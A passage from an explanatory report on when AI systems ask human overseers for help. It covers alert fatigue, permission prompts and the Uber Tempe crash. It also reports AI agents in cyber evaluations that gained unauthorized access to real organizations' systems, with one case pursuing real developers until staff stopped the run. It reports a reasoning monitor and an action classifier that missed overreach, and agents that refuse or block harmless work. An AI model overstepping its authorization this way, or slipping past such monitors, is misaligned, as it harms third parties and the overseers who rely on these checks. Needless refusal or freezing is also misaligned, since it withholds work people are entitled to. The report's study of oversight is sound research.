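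Another possibility is to let the overseer answer "undetermined". The studies of dots, proposals and similarity each required one of two answers, so they can't show whether people would use this option well. MultiPref allowed ties, but a tie is a definite judgement that two responses are about equally good. Some overseers might choose "undetermined" just to avoid a hard question, so a test would need difficult cases with known answers as well as cases that people have not settled.

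Giving people more time could help them think through their answers, but the experiments on rules suggest it may also lead them to read rules more literally. Those results don't establish which answers people would stand by later. Presenting arguments on both sides might help with questions nobody has considered before. A fair test would check whether people reach the same view when the arguments come in a different order, and whether they still hold it weeks later. If the system writes the arguments, it may steer people towards its own initial answer.

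Repeating questions and asking several people have better support, at least as ways to measure uncertainty, and are most useful together. McCloskey and Glucksberg showed that repeating questions exposes unstable answers, and Zhang's reward models showed that a system can learn from the spread in different people's answers. Neither study tested whether an agent would act better if it used this information.

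| Same person, asked later | Other people | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Same answer | A shared preference, or wording that influences everyone alike | Reword the question, and act if the answer holds |
| Same answer | Different answers | People have different preferences | Follow the person affected, or ask whoever has authority to decide |
| Different answers | Different answers | An undefined preference, or careless answers | Avoid irreversible actions until someone decides |

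If people have no defined preference, collecting more answers of the same kind would only measure their confusion more precisely. The hospital would have to choose a policy on digital copies, and its system should record the policy as a decision, along with who made it and why. The system should also keep the hypotheses about consent that conflict with the decision. The next unusual case may differ in a way those people had not considered, and the system will need these hypotheses to detect that it should ask again.

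## Deployed systems that met cases outside their concepts

An overseer can help only if the system requests help in time. Accident reports and companies' logs are useful evidence of whether systems do this, because nobody designed the difficult cases as a test of detection. They can show that a breakdown happened and, if the logs are good, what the system registered beforehand. They are much weaker evidence of how often breakdowns happen, since people investigate crashes and break-ins but seldom the cases where a concept failed harmlessly. They also can't show what a better detector would have done, because each event happened only once.

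### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software registered, to a tenth of a second. The report is unusually detailed evidence of a system failing to recognize a case outside its design.

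The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its recent movements and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one.

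| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
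| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and path |

Whenever the software changed the object's class, it discarded the object's track, its record of where the object had been. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but without a track the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the class stayed the same long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that she would move along the next lane with the traffic.

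The software kept switching its classification of one object between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". These were competing hypotheses, so the switching was a disagreement signal, but the software didn't treat it as a warning and reported no fault during the trip. Each switch also erased the object's track. The track could have exposed the error, because a vehicle following its lane doesn't move steadily sideways.

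The software used the class "other" for objects it could not identify. It treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, which made the car less cautious around them than around objects it had identified.

The car had time to act on the disagreement. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and its software normally limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The class had changed at least five times by 2.6 seconds before impact, so a rule that stopped the car after three or four changes would probably have prevented the collision.

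The NTSB's table doesn't show whether that would have been a good rule, because it covers only one object on one trip, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If the system also reclassified parked cars and bushes several times on an ordinary trip, the rule would have made the cars stop constantly.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency that it couldn't resolve within its braking limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber said it had added because of false alarms. The software didn't sound an alarm for the human operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design didn't allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe.

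Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision had contributed. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The software's errors were only part of the cause, but it did not raise an alarm until five seconds after it first changed its classification of the pedestrian.

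Two companies estimated how other software would have handled the same situation. Volvo, which made the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which was inactive while Uber's software was driving. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements, the simulated car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The claim is plausible because the revised software keeps an object's track when its class changes. But Uber revised the software after studying this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle another unfamiliar case.

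### Agents that acted on real organizations

Anyone watching the road in Tempe could have recognized a pedestrian. Several AI agents later faced a harder question, whether they had permission to act on a computer system. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of information. As long as the agent can reach only those systems, it is allowed to attack any system it can reach. In several tests in 2026, agents could also reach the real internet, so being able to reach a system no longer meant they were allowed to attack it.

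Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to search. All three models registered some sign that their targets were real.

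| Model | What it registered | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real | Continued, reasoning in two runs that the real company must be part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet | Decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and went ahead |
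| Internal research model | Recognized late in its run that the target had no connection with the exercise | Stopped |

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they met was simulated. It was cautiously encouraged that the newest model had stopped, but noted that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

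In a later assessment, Anthropic revised this view and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize the signs, but its earlier actions and conclusions seem to have biased how it interpreted them.

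Recognizing the signs was not enough to make the model stop either. The researchers restarted it just before it committed to its plan and gave it stronger evidence that the systems were real. It then said they might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took steps outside the exercise in about 45%, much as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. The reasoning models that expressed doubts but still gave a definite answer had a similar problem.

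A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring after the reruns. When restarted from the point where it recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when researchers gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always used it within four turns of losing its original target. The recorded runs had no such command, and no person took part between the model's actions, so no one could have answered a request for clarification.

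Anthropic tested a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A tool that describes activations in words indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called it simulated. Such tools can invent descriptions, so this evidence is suggestive at best, and Anthropic doesn't treat it as proof that the model knew the environment was real.

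The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't explain every case, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

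iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning from the most serious case, in which the agent thought it more likely that the public website it was using was "genuinely real". It nevertheless seems to have concluded that the software developers it found there were part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), calls it uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. The agent continued until AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers and staff ended the run.

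### Did a concept of authorization fail?

Opus 4.7 is the best candidate for a splintered concept, but the records are inconclusive. It knew the company was real but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise and shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. It therefore seems to have had a usable concept of authorization but relied on poor substitutes for it.

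Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. It may have had a sound concept of authorization and a false belief about whether the systems were real, but then stronger evidence that they were real should have changed its actions more than it did. It may instead have registered that the action could be wrong and continued because it gave finishing the task more weight. A detector for splintering might then find nothing unusual, because the concept would still be giving the right answer. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single cause.

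The number of incidents also doesn't measure how often breakdowns occur. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, but it began by filtering for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that applied its idea of permission too broadly inside a closed environment.

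### How often a coding agent asks

Incident reports leave out ordinary sessions in which an agent asks a question and nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes some of these among about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both happened more often on harder tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster, more than doubling in frequency from the simplest tasks to the most complex.

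Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but harder tasks also involve more decisions, so some of the increase may reflect more opportunities to ask. Anthropic also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

The reasons for stopping are more informative about value concepts. The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to request missing passwords or other access in 12%, and to ask for approval before acting in 11%. Most of these stops concern missing information or a choice of method. Some requests for approval may have involved doubt about whether an action was permitted, but the categories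 are too broad to tell.

Interruptions partly show which questions the agent failed to ask. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first. Interruption rates also varied with experience, from about 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced users. Users don't interrupt when they don't notice a mistake, so these figures may omit the worst misses.

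People may also be less involved in complex tasks, where they are needed most. In a separate sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These are upper estimates, because the classifier sometimes mistakenly recorded human involvement where there was none.

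All these figures come from a developer studying its own product. Claude classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Claude Code users mostly write software, where tests can reveal many mistakes quickly, so the results may not carry over to medicine or law. The data ends in early 2026, so it doesn't cover the newer models in the July incidents.

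The most serious gap is that nobody recorded when the agent should have asked. Laboratory tests can include cases where a question is known to be needed, but counting questions in the field can't show whether an agent asks at the right moments or asks often and still misses the important cases. To measure this, independent reviewers would need full sessions from consenting users, including uninterrupted sessions, and would have to mark where a question was needed before seeing whether the agent asked.

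## False alarms, alert fatigue and the cost of stopping

A system that asked before every action would never miss a case where it should ask, but its overseers would soon stop reading the questions. Even a good detector can cause this problem if the value concept rarely stops applying.

Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is a breakdown, and a detector catches 99% of breakdowns and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound cases. A million cases then include 100 breakdowns, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 sound cases. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. If p is the share of breakdowns, h the share of them that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

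p h / (p h + (1 − p) f).

Catching every breakdown would add only one real alarm to the 99. For half of the alarms to be real, (1 − p) f has to equal p h, so f has to fall to about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of its earlier value. Axelsson made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector, and that the rate it needs may sometimes be unattainable.

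If scores are distributed as in the earlier table of miss rates, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has to miss about 79% of breakdowns for half of its alarms to be real.

### What people do with alarms that are mostly false

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe drugs that may interact badly. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of these alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the average at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

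Overriding an alert can be the right decision. If 99 alarms in 100 are false, a perfect doctor would override 99% of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of drug alert. Experts in those studies judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. A common reason for overriding was that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. But all five studies that looked for harm found that inappropriate overrides increased it.

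Removing unimportant alerts in advance helps only partly. The clinics in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had done this, and doctors still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers considered 68.2% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, but some of the others exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so it may overstate how careless doctors are in general.

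Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from the quality of the alerts. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students do arithmetic while monitoring an alarm in a simulated chemical plant. The students knew how often the alarm was right. When only 10% of alarms were real, they responded to about 16% of all alarms in the second half of the experiment. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of them.

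Ignoring every alarm was a sensible way to earn points when most alarms were false and students couldn't check them, because a right decision gained two points and a wrong one lost two. In a second experiment, 80 other students could check each alarm against the plant's data, which took about eight seconds. When 10% of the alarms were real, they made the right decision 98% of the time, and hardly anyone ignored alarms. But in the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, students completed about 61 arithmetic tasks on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The benefit of checking also depended on how much other work people had.

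False alarms and misses damage trust in different ways. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, 88 people used a flight simulator with a warning system that was either 90% or 60% reliable. Lower reliability made people less likely to follow warnings only when the errors were mostly false alarms. When the errors were mostly misses, people were less likely to assume that no warning meant no problem. Designers can lose patience with false alarms too. Uber delayed emergency braking in its test cars because of them.

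The number of alerts may matter as well as their accuracy. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more alerts and reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. Busier wards could both produce more alerts and tire nurses more, so the alerts may not have been the cause.

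### Habitual approval

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than hospital software raises an alert. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. These prompts depend on the type of action, not on the agent's uncertainty, and most of the actions are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts.

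Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Still, the decline is what one would expect if approving had become a habit.

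Many users also turn off some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. However reliable the detector is, users can't catch a problem in an action they were never asked to approve.

### When stopping causes harm

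Even if people read every question, a system may have to wait for the answer. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park.

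Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct the streets in an earthquake, flood or fire. It also reported that the outage had knocked out mobile networks, so lost connections may have contributed to the delays, though Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Waymo didn't report how many confirmations changed what a car did, so its account is good evidence of the delays the questions caused but not of how useful the questions were.

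A queue can grow quickly when one event confuses every copy of a system. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, and a fleet normally sends 10 a minute, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the team falls behind by 20 requests every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. A splintered concept could have the same effect, because every copy would be unsure about the same new kind of case.

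A cautious system can also stop without asking anyone. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot moving through a crowd judges every path forward unsafe and stops. The robot predicts where each person will go, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, the areas where people might be can cover every route.

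Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can freeze even with exact predictions of everyone's path. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, although they would make room if the robot approached. Trautman built a planner that accounts for this cooperation and tested it against others in 488 runs in a university dining hall. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. In one run, a robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way, so excessive caution can be dangerous too.

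A system with many hypotheses about human values could freeze in a similar way. Suppose it rejects any action that at least one hypothesis rules out, and each hypothesis independently rules out 5% of actions. With 10 hypotheses, about 60% of actions remain acceptable. With 100, only 0.6% do, and a system choosing among 20 actions has an 89% chance of rejecting them all. Real hypotheses would overlap in what they rule out, so the effect would be weaker, but adding hypotheses to catch more breakdowns still leaves fewer actions that are acceptable under all of them.

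Language models show a milder form of this when they refuse harmless requests or ask about clear ones, as the CLEAT agent sometimes did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a closely related error rate for a classifier that reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's employees. If errors were independent, a task with 100 actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one needless block. Because this rate is for a check on actions, it doesn't show how often chat models refuse harmless requests.

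### A rule for when to ask

Asking is worthwhile if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

p × L × a > c.

The system should ask when p × L × a is greater than c, which is the same as p being greater than c/(L × a). Here p is the probability that the concept no longer applies in this case, L is the loss that a right answer would avoid, a is the chance of getting a right answer in time, and c is the loss from the query and the delay.

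Suppose the sorting machine might put a furred cube in the wrong bin, where someone can easily retrieve it, while a hospital's system might be about to delete the only copy of some patient records.

| | Wrong bin | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided (L) | $2 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of a right answer (a) | 90% | 50% |
| Cost of query and delay (c) | $1 | $50 |
| Ask if the probability of breakdown exceeds | 56% | 0.01% |

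An alarm that is real only 1% of the time is far below the threshold for the sorting machine and far above the one for the hospital records. For the records, it justifies a $50 question because the expected benefit is 0.01 × $1,000,000 × 0.5 = $5,000. The detector from the start of this section would therefore be worth having in the hospital even though 99% of its alarms are false, but its alarms should be ignored at the sorting machine. Responding to every alarm in the same way would be wrong in one of these cases. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

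The quantities in the rule also affect each other. The share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5% over a long session. If a falls that much, the threshold more than triples, from about 0.6% to 2% when the loss is $1,000 and a query costs $1. Each unnecessary question therefore makes later ones less useful, and developers should include that effect in c. The value of c also rises as a queue grows, especially for a car waiting in the road. Even when people are attentive, a is low if they have never settled what the concept means in the new case.

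The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the detector misses a breakdown, p will be low and the system will act without asking, even when the potential loss is enormous. For a few irreversible actions, it may be safer to require approval regardless of p.

### Fewer questions and safer waiting

One remedy is to batch questions that have the same cause. During the San Francisco power cut, a single answer about the outage could have served hundreds of cars. Waymo has since started giving its whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. With batching, however,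 one wrong answer would affect the whole fleet.

People may pay more attention to grouped decisions, though the evidence is indirect. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan covers many steps, which gives the user something substantial to judge. But plans also involve matters of taste and method, so users would probably reject more of them even if they paid equal attention to both. A fair test would present the same dangerous step once inside a plan and once as a separate prompt.

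More direct evidence supports ranking alerts by their stakes. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 124,000 prescriptions that software flagged at a Shanghai hospital.

| Level of alert | What the doctor had to do | Share of prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
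| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The last figure mostly reflects the rules, because the software would not issue these prescriptions unless the doctor revised them. The gap between reminders and warnings is more informative, although the two levels also covered different problems. Reminders made up 42% of alerts and stopped almost nothing, so they took up attention for little benefit. The hospital reserved the mandatory level for fewer than 3% of alerts, which is probably why doctors tolerated it. Other hospitals have tried ranked alerts, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems* found support for them only in single-site studies.

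To rank its alarms about value concepts, a system would need to estimate how much harm a mistake would do separately from how likely the concept is to have stopped applying. It might correctly classify deleting records as irreversible even if it can't tell whether its concept of permission still applies. It could then flag a slightly doubtful deletion before a reversible change that seems quite likely to be wrong.

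The Shanghai system also had a poor default. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription and a pharmacist was online, the software issued the prescription if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 reviews, and 221 of those prescriptions went ahead. When pharmacists responded in time, they objected to about one in five prescriptions, so the time limit probably let through some they would have stopped.

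Holding the prescription would be safer for most drugs, but the delay could harm a patient who needs urgent treatment. A car that stops in a junction while it waits is in a worse place than one that pulls over. The default therefore has to suit the situation, and a system should choose one before it asks, while it can still act. None of these studies compared different defaults directly, so the evidence for choosing them this way is mostly the harm that bad defaults have caused.

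A second automatic check has the best measurements, though most come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Claude Code's auto mode first applies a fast filter that tends to block when in doubt, then a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision.

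| | Fast filter alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 1 action in 10,000 were overreaching, the second check would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 50. It also lets more overreaching actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

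The misses are especially relevant to value concepts. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" some code as consent to overwrite the code's history, without establishing whether the request covered that. A second model that shares the first model's mistaken concept won't catch the resulting errors, so this remedy reduces false alarms more reliably than it catches splintering.

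False alarms from this check cause little disruption because the agent usually just tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to asking the user. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the planted commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later ran tests with synthetic attacks and found that improvements lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

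Results from real use agree, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that a model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

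Anthropic still recommends that people personally review risky changes to important systems. Sparing them the routine prompts should help, but probably won't be enough, since even early in a session the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. A reviewer would also need time and a practical way to check what an action will do, which is what helped the students in the simulated plant.
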